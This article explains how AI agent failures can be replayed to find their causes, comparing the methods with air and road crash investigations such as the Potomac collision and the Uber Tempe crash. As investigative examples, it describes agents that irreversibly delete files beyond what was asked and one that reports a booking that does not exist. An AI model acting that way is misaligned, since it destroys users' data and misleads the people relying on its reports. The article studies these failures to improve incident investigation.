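# Replaying AI incidents to find their causes, compared with physical accident investigation

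## What does it mean to replay an AI failure?

Replaying an AI failure means running the AI system again on the input it had during an incident, to find out why it went wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or comes close to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts near harm. The wider definition suits an investigator better because a near miss can have the same cause as a disaster.

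The natural comparison is with air crashes. An aircraft crashes once, and the impact and fire destroy part of the evidence. Investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers" in the trade (Macrae, 2021, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*), search the wreckage and assemble the fragments into a coherent account (Ziakkas, 2025). They can test parts and run simulations, but they can't repeat the flight with the same aircraft and crew in the same conditions.

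A language model is a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, load it on another machine and give it the same text as many times as they like without altering it. In principle, this lets AI investigators run an experiment that crash investigators never could. How much they can learn from it depends on what they rerun, and people use "replay" for at least four different things.

### From text to action

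The file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. To produce an answer, software cuts the input into tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. After "these files look like", the token "duplicates" might get 40%, "old" 15%, and thousands of others almost nothing. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

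That random draw is the main reason the same question can get different answers. An operator can turn it off and always take the most likely token, although Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why hosted models still vary a little even then. The model itself stores nothing between calls, so anyone who has saved the weights, the complete input and the random draws has everything the output depended on, apart from small differences in arithmetic.

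An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. The model only writes text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the code that assembles the model's input, detects tool calls in its output, runs them and feeds the results back in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. It also distinguishes the transcript (the logged sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results) from the outcome (the state of the world at the end). For example, a transcript can end with a booking agent reporting that a flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation.

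An agent's failure involves both a model, whose file stays the same, and an environment that keeps changing. Emails arrive, prices change, and the agent's own actions alter whatever it was working on. Copying the model doesn't restore the environment to its state at the time of the failure.

### One deletion, replayed four ways

Suppose a design firm gives an agent access to its shared drive, and an employee types "tidy up the Projects folder". The agent lists the folder and finds a subfolder named Old. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, it notes that the contents look like duplicates. It then runs a command to delete Old and everything under it. One entry in Old is a link to another part of the drive, which holds the only copy of a customer's files. The command follows the link and deletes those files too.

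The case is invented but plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a loss that involved links much like the one above. The professor's agent later blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". An investigator should give such a confession very little weight, because the model generates it after the deletion, from a new input that includes the user's angry messages, and may have no access to whatever produced the deletion.

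In an **exact rerun**, the investigator runs the same model on the same logged input so that it gives the same output, token for token. The shared drive no longer has to exist, because the folder listing is in the log and the investigator can feed it back to the model as text. Some serving software makes exact reruns possible even with random sampling turned on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting that fixes the random seed of each request.

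If the rerun produces the delete command again, the log is complete enough to account for it, and investigators don't have to assume an intruder or a different model version. Specialists can also use the rerun to look inside the model at the moment of the decision. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators may need to re-simulate an incident to find out which internal concepts or features explain the behaviour. But an exact rerun can't by itself show whether the deletion was a fluke, because every repeat gives the same deletion and so adds no new observation.

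**Resampling** estimates how often the failure recurs. The investigator keeps the model and the logged input the same and lets the random draws vary. If the agent deletes Old in 31 runs out of 100, it has a tendency to do so in this situation, and other customers with similar folders are probably at risk. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is not enough for causal claims, because a model defines a distribution of possible chains and the log preserves only one of them.

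Resampling can also start partway through the transcript. If the deletion rate is 31% when resampling starts from the beginning but 88% when it starts just after the words about duplicates, the outcome became likely around those words. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) builds a method on this idea, resampling a step and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Resampling still doesn't explain why the model wrote those words. Rare failures are also hard to catch this way. If a failure occurs in one run in a thousand, a hundred resamples will miss it about nine times in ten (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), yet a popular agent would produce it every day.

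In some of the hundred runs, the agent will do something it didn't do in the original incident, such as opening a file in Old to check it. The log has no result for that action, so from there on the investigator needs a working copy of the drive, restored to its state just before the step, and restoring a state is harder than saving the files.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps for testing agents, with no model involved. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test verdict. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in the printed expiry times of login tokens, but in four runs the databases ended up different. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 runs matched.

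Replayed copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original, so an investigator who compares only the copies could study the wrong event without realizing it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored snapshots of a test environment five times each, and the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states they tried. But they differed from the original live run in 9 of the 24 states, or in 20 when the simulated tools failed more often. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every state matched the live run.

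In a **changed rerun**, the investigator runs the logged input again with one element altered, to test whether that element mattered. If the investigator edits the folder listing to label the link "link to customer files" and deletions fall from 31 in 100 to 2, the missing label mattered. If the investigator then restores the listing, changes the request to "tidy up, but keep everything", and deletions fall to zero, the wording mattered too. The two results are compatible, and a changed rerun doesn't settle which factor the firm should call *the* cause.

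In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) carefully replayed 62 failed agent runs from a simulated retailer's back office. They asked other models to name one step in each run and a better action for it. Their software restored the environment to the moment before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times, then another five with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo, which corrects for runs that would have recovered anyway. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points.

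Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a fix can work without addressing the earliest cause. If the design firm's agent had copied the whole drive to a backup one step before the deletion, the customer's files would have survived, but the backup would not have helped explain why the agent deleted them.

If the original can't be restored because the provider has withdrawn the model or the log has expired, the investigator can build a **recreation**, a new situation that resembles the incident, using a dummy drive, invented customer files, a misplaced link, a similar request and whatever model is available. If that agent deletes the files, that shows this kind of failure can happen, and the investigator can vary the set-up freely to see what causes it. The result is still only evidence about a type of event, as a crash test is evidence about a type of car. A recreation in which nothing goes wrong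 is much weaker evidence, because the new model may be better or the investigator may have left out a detail that mattered.

Practitioners don't always distinguish an exact rerun from a recreation. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) advises clients to "re-create the failure" from preserved data, configurations and model artifacts with controlled seeds, which is much closer to an exact rerun.

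### Why rerun the model at all?

The argument for replay is mostly that the usual way to explain an agent's failure, reading the transcript and naming the step that looks bad, is weak. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader of transcripts cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure modes drawn from 150 transcripts, which reports that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. An investigator reading the design firm's log would notice that the agent never checked what was in Old, but perhaps it skips this check in every run and usually succeeds anyway. Rerunning the incident with the check forced can show whether it would have made a difference in this case.

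Replay is also repeatable, so a second team with the same materials can test a disputed finding. It can be cheap, too. Liu and Lu, two independent researchers, carried out 284 re-executions in their main study on ordinary processors without paying for any new model calls. Long runs with a large model cost more, but they don't require building another aircraft, as repeating a plane crash would.

One objection to all this is that the model is only one part of what failed. Macrae contrasts two styles of governing AI safety. One finds a deviant individual or component and removes it. The other, which he takes from air crash investigation, looks for the conditions that shaped the behaviour at every level from the technology to the regulator. He was arguing against blame and wasn't discussing replay, but the same concern applies to replay. Because the model is stored as a file, it is the easiest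 part of the system to run again, and investigators could easily be tempted to look for the cause there.

A rerun can change the scaffold, the tools or the user's request as easily as the model, so replay can test much of what surrounds the model. But it doesn't show why the firm had no backup, or why someone gave a tidying agent permission to delete.

### Sorting the possible causes

Before changing anything in a rerun, an investigator needs a list of factors that might have contributed to the failure. Ezell and colleagues provide one in a three-part framework, adapted from the "human factors" methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident back through a chain of causes.

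- System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's own text) and the scaffold.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, sorted into observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution of actions.

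Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm and arise from the other two. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without claiming that an AI has a human-like mind.

In the folder case, the agent overlooked the link (observation), took the files for duplicates (understanding) and chose to delete them instead of moving them (decision-making). The contextual factors include a vague request, an unlabelled link and a tool with more power than the job needed. A scaffold that carries out deletions without asking for confirmation is a system factor. Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories can overlap, because they want the sorting to lead to remedies.

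Replay can test some of these factors much more easily than others. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the system prompt. Anyone with the model and the logs could test that explanation in minutes by removing the change and rerunning the conversations. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. Rerunning the flawed model would reproduce the flattery without testing this hypothesis. That requires comparing the model with versions trained without one change or another, and training those versions if they don't exist.

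Ezell and colleagues present the framework as a source of hypotheses and set out which records developers would have to keep for anyone to test them. They concede that it isn't exhaustive and that the science of how agents go wrong is young. The aviation scheme they cite as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole. Their three categories have no equivalent, an omission that bears directly on Macrae's objection. Sidhu and colleagues do ask for that organisational context, including records of oversight structures, approvals and changes made after deployment. For the design firm, that would mean finding out who approved the agent's access to the shared drive and whether anyone had asked what else was on it.

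## How do crash investigators find a cause when the crash cannot be rerun?

Crash investigators can't rerun a flight, but they can recreate much of what happened during it. They collect the surviving evidence, work out the order of events, and then test their explanation on spare parts, aircraft of the same type, and simulators. Most of these tests recreate what happened, and a few come close to rerunning the flight with something changed.

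On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates US civil aviation accidents, spent a year on the case. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), documents nearly every step of the usual method of crash investigation.

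### Site and wreckage

For a major accident, the NTSB sends a Go Team whose specialists are each responsible for one part of the investigation. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, more than 100 specialists may take part, representing as many as a dozen "parties" such as the airline and the manufacturer. The parties help gather facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone analyses those facts and decides the cause (NTSB 2024). AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007) put the work on site at seven to 20 days, less than a tenth of the whole investigation.

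Investigators secure the site and map the debris before anyone moves it, because a part that broke off early often lands apart from the rest. In Washington, Army engineers and Navy salvage specialists surveyed the riverbed with sonar and divers' helmet cameras. The jet's main wreckage lay about 2,345 feet from the end of runway 33, the outer part of its left wing about 450 feet farther out, and the helicopter about 3,730 feet from the runway. Salvage crews recovered more than 90% of the jet.

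A two-foot piece of the helicopter's tail rotor blade was stuck in the underside of the jet's rear fuselage. The front edge of the jet's left wing had a straight 52-inch slash, and fibres found on the wing and landing gear matched the helicopter's main rotor blades. Investigators could tell from this physical evidence, and from the heights on the two flight recorders, that the helicopter had hit the jet from below. The physical evidence did not show why two qualified crews had flown into each other in clear weather.

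### What the recorders add

Airliners carry two crash-resistant recorders. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and on newly built aircraft it logs at least 88 of them. The cockpit voice recorder captures speech, radio calls and background sounds, from which specialists can often work out engine speed or when a warning went off. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* specifies that both must survive an impact of 3,400 g, half an hour at 1,100°C and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. A committee that includes the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to the audio and writes the transcript.

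In the Washington collision, the most useful evidence came from comparing the tower's recording of the radio calls with the helicopter's. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) described the differences to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The tower told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but that word is missing from the helicopter's recording because of poor reception. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the key words. An investigator who had only the tower's recording could easily have concluded that the crew ignored an instruction.

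Recorders have gaps and errors. The helicopter's recorder stored neither position nor clock time, so the NTSB aligned its data with the jet's by matching the moment of impact. The helicopter's recorder also had no data on when the crew pressed the transmit switch, although its documentation listed that measurement. One field labeled as altitude corrected for local air pressure actually held the uncorrected value.

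Voice recordings have also been too short, because most recorders keep only two hours of audio and then overwrite the oldest. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the ground before it climbed away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio, and investigators had no direct evidence of what the pilots thought they were seeing.

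The NTSB asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, published the requirement in February 2026 in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Between those dates, overwritten audio hampered at least 14 more investigations. The rule covers only newly built aircraft, and the longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than the old one. Even with a longer recorder, the audio still has to be preserved for investigators. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) describes a separate FAA safety alert on preserving audio, issued after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost a door plug in 2024 and its cockpit audio was not preserved.

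### Broken parts

A broken surface shows how the metal failed. Fatigue leaves marks from a crack that grew a little with each load, while overload leaves marks from a single excessive force. Metallurgists can therefore often tell damage that came before a crash from damage the crash caused. In the Washington investigation, they had to check the thin pipes that feed air pressure to the helicopter's altimeters, because a pipe that came loose before the accident would have given the crew a false altitude. The NTSB laboratory found that every fracture was caused by overload and that no fitting had been loose beforehand.

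Some parts recovered from a crash still work. Investigators took a circuit card from the helicopter's transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and height, and plugged it into an identical undamaged unit. The settings still stored on the card showed that the helicopter had not been broadcasting its position. Reading a surviving part this way is about as close as crash investigators get to loading the original file, as in the replay of an AI incident. Both of the helicopter's pressure altimeters were too damaged to test, and nobody could establish which night vision goggles each crew member had worn.

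### Breaking a second Comet

When the wreckage suggests a cause but can't confirm it, investigators can try to make the same thing happen to another aircraft. They tried this with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, after one broke up near Elba on January 10, 1954, and another near Naples on April 8. According to Time's *Science*, investigators at Farnborough in England flew a third Comet to look for dangerous stresses and pressurized the fuel tanks of a fourth to see whether they would burst, but neither test produced a disaster.

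They also built a steel tank around the fuselage of a fifth Comet, G-ALYU, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. According to a 1954 account held by Learning on Screen, the tank was 112 feet long, 20 feet wide and 16 feet high, and the rig loaded the wings as gusts would while it pressurised the cabin. The team filled both the tank and the cabin with water, pumped more into the cabin until it reached its pressure in flight, then let the pressure fall and repeated the cycle. Water hardly compresses, so when the cabin failed it split, rather than exploding and destroying the evidence as it would have if filled with compressed air. In a similar test on another Comet, one cycle took little more than a minute, so a rig like this could simulate years of flying in weeks.

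G-ALYU's cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*. This proved that a Comet cabin could fail from fatigue, but not that fatigue had caused the crash off Elba. The N.Z. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reported that Percy Walker, head of the structures department at Farnborough, agreed under cross-examination that no cabin had failed before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. G-ALYP, the aircraft that crashed off Elba, had flown fewer than 4,000. Fatigue life varies widely between structures built to the same drawings, so the gap didn't refute the theory, but it left some doubt.

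The wreckage supplied most of the missing evidence. Salvage crews had raised 70% of the Elba aircraft from the seabed by the end of August 1954, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The court of inquiry, quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, reasoned that the cabin was the first part to fail at Elba, that it failed in the same basic way as the cabin in the tank, and that the aircraft's other known defects played no part.

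For the Naples crash, the court had the same tank test and the same type of aircraft, but no wreckage, because salvage was impossible. The minister told Parliament that the court had given no definite answer on the cause (Hansard, 1955).

 

### A valve, a block of foam and a computer

Investigators had almost no evidence of what caused the crash of USAir flight 427, whereas the Comet had left a pattern to look for. On September 8, 1994, the Boeing 737 rolled to the left near Pittsburgh and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. Investigators suspected a hydraulic valve that moves the rudder. It has two metal slides, one inside the other, and the recovered valve had no marks showing that either had jammed.

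Investigators tried to make the rudder valve jam. They fed it metal chips to see whether its slides would shear them, and tested it with silt and with air in the hydraulic fluid. A retired valve designer named Vick then remembered a test from 30 years earlier, in which a prototype had stuck for a few seconds when hot fluid hit cold metal. The NTSB had not tried this because the pilots had not mentioned a hydraulic problem on the cockpit tape, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Probable Cause*. When the team chilled the valve far below freezing and injected fluid at about 170°F, the outer slide stuck to its housing. The inner slide could then travel too far and move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command.

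The valve jammed only in the harshest version of the test, and there was no evidence that flight 427 had met such temperatures. The test therefore showed a possible mechanism for the crash, but not that it had occurred on that flight. The NTSB then turned to the recorders. It found that the cockpit sounds, a computer simulation of the flight and the evidence on the pilots' behaviour were all consistent with a rudder reversal. It also found that the pilots' behaviour was not consistent with a crew holding full left rudder for more than 20 seconds (both findings are reproduced in FAA, 2022). The NTSB concluded that the same kind of reversal had most likely occurred in two other 737 events, in 1991 and 1996.

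AVweb's *USAir 427* records that the pilots' union had argued that some jams leave no marks. That may well be true, but then an unmarked valve can't count as evidence against a jam. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* reflects this difficulty in saying that the rudder "most likely" moved against the pilots' command because of a jam, and Boeing redesigned the valve.

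A test can also settle an argument about whether something is possible. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. Launch film had shown a piece of insulating foam hitting the left wing, but many engineers doubted that anything so light could break the wing's hard carbon edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes how a team fired a 1.67-pound block of foam from a gas gun at a real wing panel at more than 500 miles per hour. The foam punched a hole about 16 inches across. An earlier shot at a different panel had only cracked it, so the result depended on the set-up. Debris and sensor data had already pointed to the panel that the foam broke through, so the board could treat the shot as more than a demonstration that foam could break the wing.

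Computer failures can be harder to recreate than metal failures. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report traced them to a combination of two faults. One of three units that measure air data sent brief false values, or spikes, for the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight control computers had a filter for bad values, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past it. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

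Engineers could work out the filter's weakness from its rules, but they could not fully explain the spikes. The flight data recorder had logged the spikes, yet the unit behaved normally through a long series of tests. The bureau concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but never found what triggered the error. It considered a stray high-energy particle from space but lacked the evidence to confirm or rule it out. Investigators knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit.

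The recorder had kept some of the unit's outputs but not its internal state, so nobody could restart the unit from the moment before the fault. An investigator who has a language model's weights and complete input is in a much better position to replay a failure. Even so, Airbus was able to make passengers safer by fixing the filter without knowing what had caused the spikes.

### Flying the last minutes again

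In the Washington crash, no part had obviously failed, so the NTSB recreated the conditions. The helicopter had been flying above the maximum altitude for its route, but its recorded pressure altitude was about 100 feet too low. Pilots wearing chest cameras filmed the altimeters while flying three similar helicopters, and the altimeters read low in all three. The Army then added up the errors that the specifications allow from the instrument, the air pushed down by the rotor, and the temperature. Together, these errors could explain the difference even if every altimeter was within its limits, so the crew may have relied on an altimeter that read low but was working as specified.

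Investigators scanned the cockpits with lasers and rebuilt the views in a commercial flight simulator to find out what each crew could have seen. They checked these views against real flights over the river, on nights they chose for a north wind and no moon. They found flaws, such as landmarks that were far too bright in the simulation. Even with these flaws, the helicopter would clearly have been hard for the jet's pilots to see, because it would have been a small object among the city lights until about 10 seconds before impact.

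Two airline crews also flew the approach in a simulator while the tower's radio calls from that night played over a speaker, and rated their workload from 1 to 10. The first crew gave the same moderate ratings with the audio as without it, while the second crew's first officer rated the workload 7. Four pilots are too small a sample to show much about pilots in general, and these four almost certainly knew how the real flight had ended.

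Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory came closest to rerunning the crash with something changed. They simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several warning systems, varying the errors in the position data. The jet's own system gave only a general traffic warning 19 seconds before the collision, because it does not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground. In the simulations, allowing those instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 65%, and a newer system with the same limit cut it by more than 90%. For both figures, the researchers took the aircraft's paths from the records but assumed that the pilots would obey within five seconds, which cannot be tested by putting the same pilots through the encounter again.

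### Interviews and probable cause

Investigators interview people to learn what the recorders did not capture, and check their answers against the recorded data. The Washington controller recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. The traffic record showed a peak of 10 aircraft at about that time, and 12 some 90 seconds before the collision, so Homendy reported that the controller probably felt overwhelmed again. This is still an inference about his state of mind, but it has a better basis than an AI agent's apology for a deletion, because the controller was remembering his own experience and the radar data could have contradicted him.

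Much of the analysis consists of ruling out possible causes. The board found no mechanical failure in either aircraft and no sign of fatigue in the crews or controllers. It also ruled out a staff shortage in the tower, because enough people were on duty to split the work, even though one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes that night. The board could not check whether alcohol had affected the controllers, because the FAA let them leave before it decided on testing and never tested them for it.

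The board then votes on a probable cause, the formal statement of why the accident happened. The statement for the Washington collision begins with the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route so near the path of landing aircraft, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, followed by the overloaded tower and the Army's failure to teach its pilots about altimeter errors.

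In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (2026), chairwoman Homendy defended this ordering on the grounds that human error is a consequence, not a cause. The rule has been useful in practice. After a train hit a truck at a badly designed crossing in Missouri in 2022, the board blamed the design instead of the driver, so the state could address 49 other crossings as well. Taken literally, though, the rule conflicts with the board's own statement, which lists the crew's error as a cause.

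The findings about organisations also vary in certainty. No experiment is needed to show that the two aircraft would not have met there if the route had run somewhere else. It is much harder to know whether a better Army safety programme would have prevented the collision. The board argued from documents and data, including records of repeated close encounters near the airport that the FAA had failed to act on. Neither testing a part or a cockpit nor rerunning the flight would have produced that evidence.

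The NTSB aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months (NTSB, *The Investigative Process*). Its preliminary report, issued after about a month, contains facts but no cause (NTSB, *Media Resources*). The USAir 427 investigation took four and a half years. In the Washington case, the board acted on the clearest danger before its final report. On March 11, 2025, about six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever the crossing runway was in use, and the FAA removed that stretch from its charts three days later.

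The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on January 27, 2026, with more than 19,000 pages of evidence on the public record. The board can't compel anyone to carry out the recommendations. By September 2026, it had classed 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. One of these was the FAA's position on requiring aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. In the board's simulation, a display using those broadcasts would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision.

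## What have investigators learned from the logs of self-driving cars?

The NTSB also investigates road crashes, including a few in which software was driving. In these cases, investigators have the vehicle, the road and the witnesses, as in any crash, plus a detailed log and an intact copy of the software. If replay can improve on ordinary crash investigation, it should do so in these cases.

### Playback and resimulation

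An automated car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software detects objects, assigns each a class such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", predicts where each will go, and plans a path that avoids them. The car can log the raw sensor data and the result of every stage. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had recorded all of this and video of the person at the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators can therefore often find the stage that failed. A language model's log has no such series of intermediate results, unless the chain of thought counts as one.

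The simplest use of a log is playback, which displays the recorded results moment by moment without running the driving software. Resimulation runs the software again on the recorded sensor data. If developers use the version that was in the car, this is close to an exact rerun. They can also do a changed rerun with a newer version to see whether an update would have detected a pedestrian sooner.

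Resimulation becomes much harder once the software does something different from what the car did on the road. Suppose the recorded car carried on at 44 mph but the new software brakes at 0.71 g. After one second the simulated car is about 11 feet behind the recorded one, and after two seconds about 46 feet. The recorded images and laser returns no longer match the simulated car's position, so engineers have to generate new ones from a model of the scene. They also have to decide how other people react, because the log can't show whether a pedestrian who hears the brakes would stop, run or keep walking.

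Engineers call a test open-loop if it uses fixed recordings and closed-loop if the simulated world responds to the car. A resampled AI agent runs into the limit of fixed recordings when it opens a file that the original agent never opened, because the log doesn't show what the file contained.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Investigators used the log to work out how the software had classified the woman as the car approached.

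| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
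| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It was designed to discard an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed, so after each change it treated her as a new object with no record of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

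The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent stop. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

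Investigators learned this from playback and from Uber's account of its design, without rerunning anything. The system had reported no sensor or software failure, and the software had done what its designers specified, so there was no equivalent of the first broken part that a metallurgist can look for.

The board depended heavily on Uber for this evidence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the software consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director. Uber produced the playback at the investigators' request. Their one independent check was the data from the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had recorded speed and other motion for a few seconds around the impact. These data agreed with Uber's log but did not include how Uber's software classified the pedestrian.

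### Would other software have stopped?

Uber later simulated the crash with a version of its software from September 2018. The NTSB reports that the new version correctly classified the woman at about 290 feet, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It braked more than four seconds before that impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation.

The result is probably right, even though Uber ran the test itself. A car braking at 0.71 g from 44 mph needs about 90 feet to stop, plus some distance while the braking force builds up. This one would have had more than 250 feet, so the result hardly depends on how the simulated pedestrian responds.

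After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, to allow for jaywalkers, and to phase out the one-second delay. The board gives a single simulation result for the new version as a whole, so nobody can tell from it which change made the difference. Uber also developed that version knowing which pedestrian the old one had missed, so its success in this scene is weak evidence of how it would respond to other pedestrians.

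Volvo's simulation depended more on assumptions. The SUV came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. To test whether that braking would have helped, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

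In the 17 successful runs of Volvo's simulation, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and the real woman turned to look at the car about 1 second before it. If the car had been braking hard when she looked, she might have kept walking or frozen. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tried the same braking system on a real Volvo with a motorised dummy, which also couldn't freeze in response to the car. The car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

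### The operator and the company

The board's most important findings in the Tempe case were mainly about the operator, not the driving software. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there again for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no input from her at that time. Records that police obtained from video-streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

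Rerunning the driving software would have revealed none of this, nor why a distracted person was alone in the car. Uber had dropped the second operator about five months earlier. It filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its training prepared operators for jaywalkers, although its software did not account for them.

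In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the operator's failure to watch the road and the automation. It then cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It didn't mention the changing classifications in the statement.

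The board reasoned that experimental software will fail, so safety depends on the protections around it. This reasoning is defensible for a test car with a trained operator, but it would be much harder to defend for a car with nobody at the wheel. Even for the test car, it puts too little blame on Uber's designers for not accounting for people who cross mid-block.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

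On October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, with a technical analysis by Exponent attached. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the recorded data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's viewing software. They describe using playback, video analysis and calculation, and do not mention rerunning the driving software.

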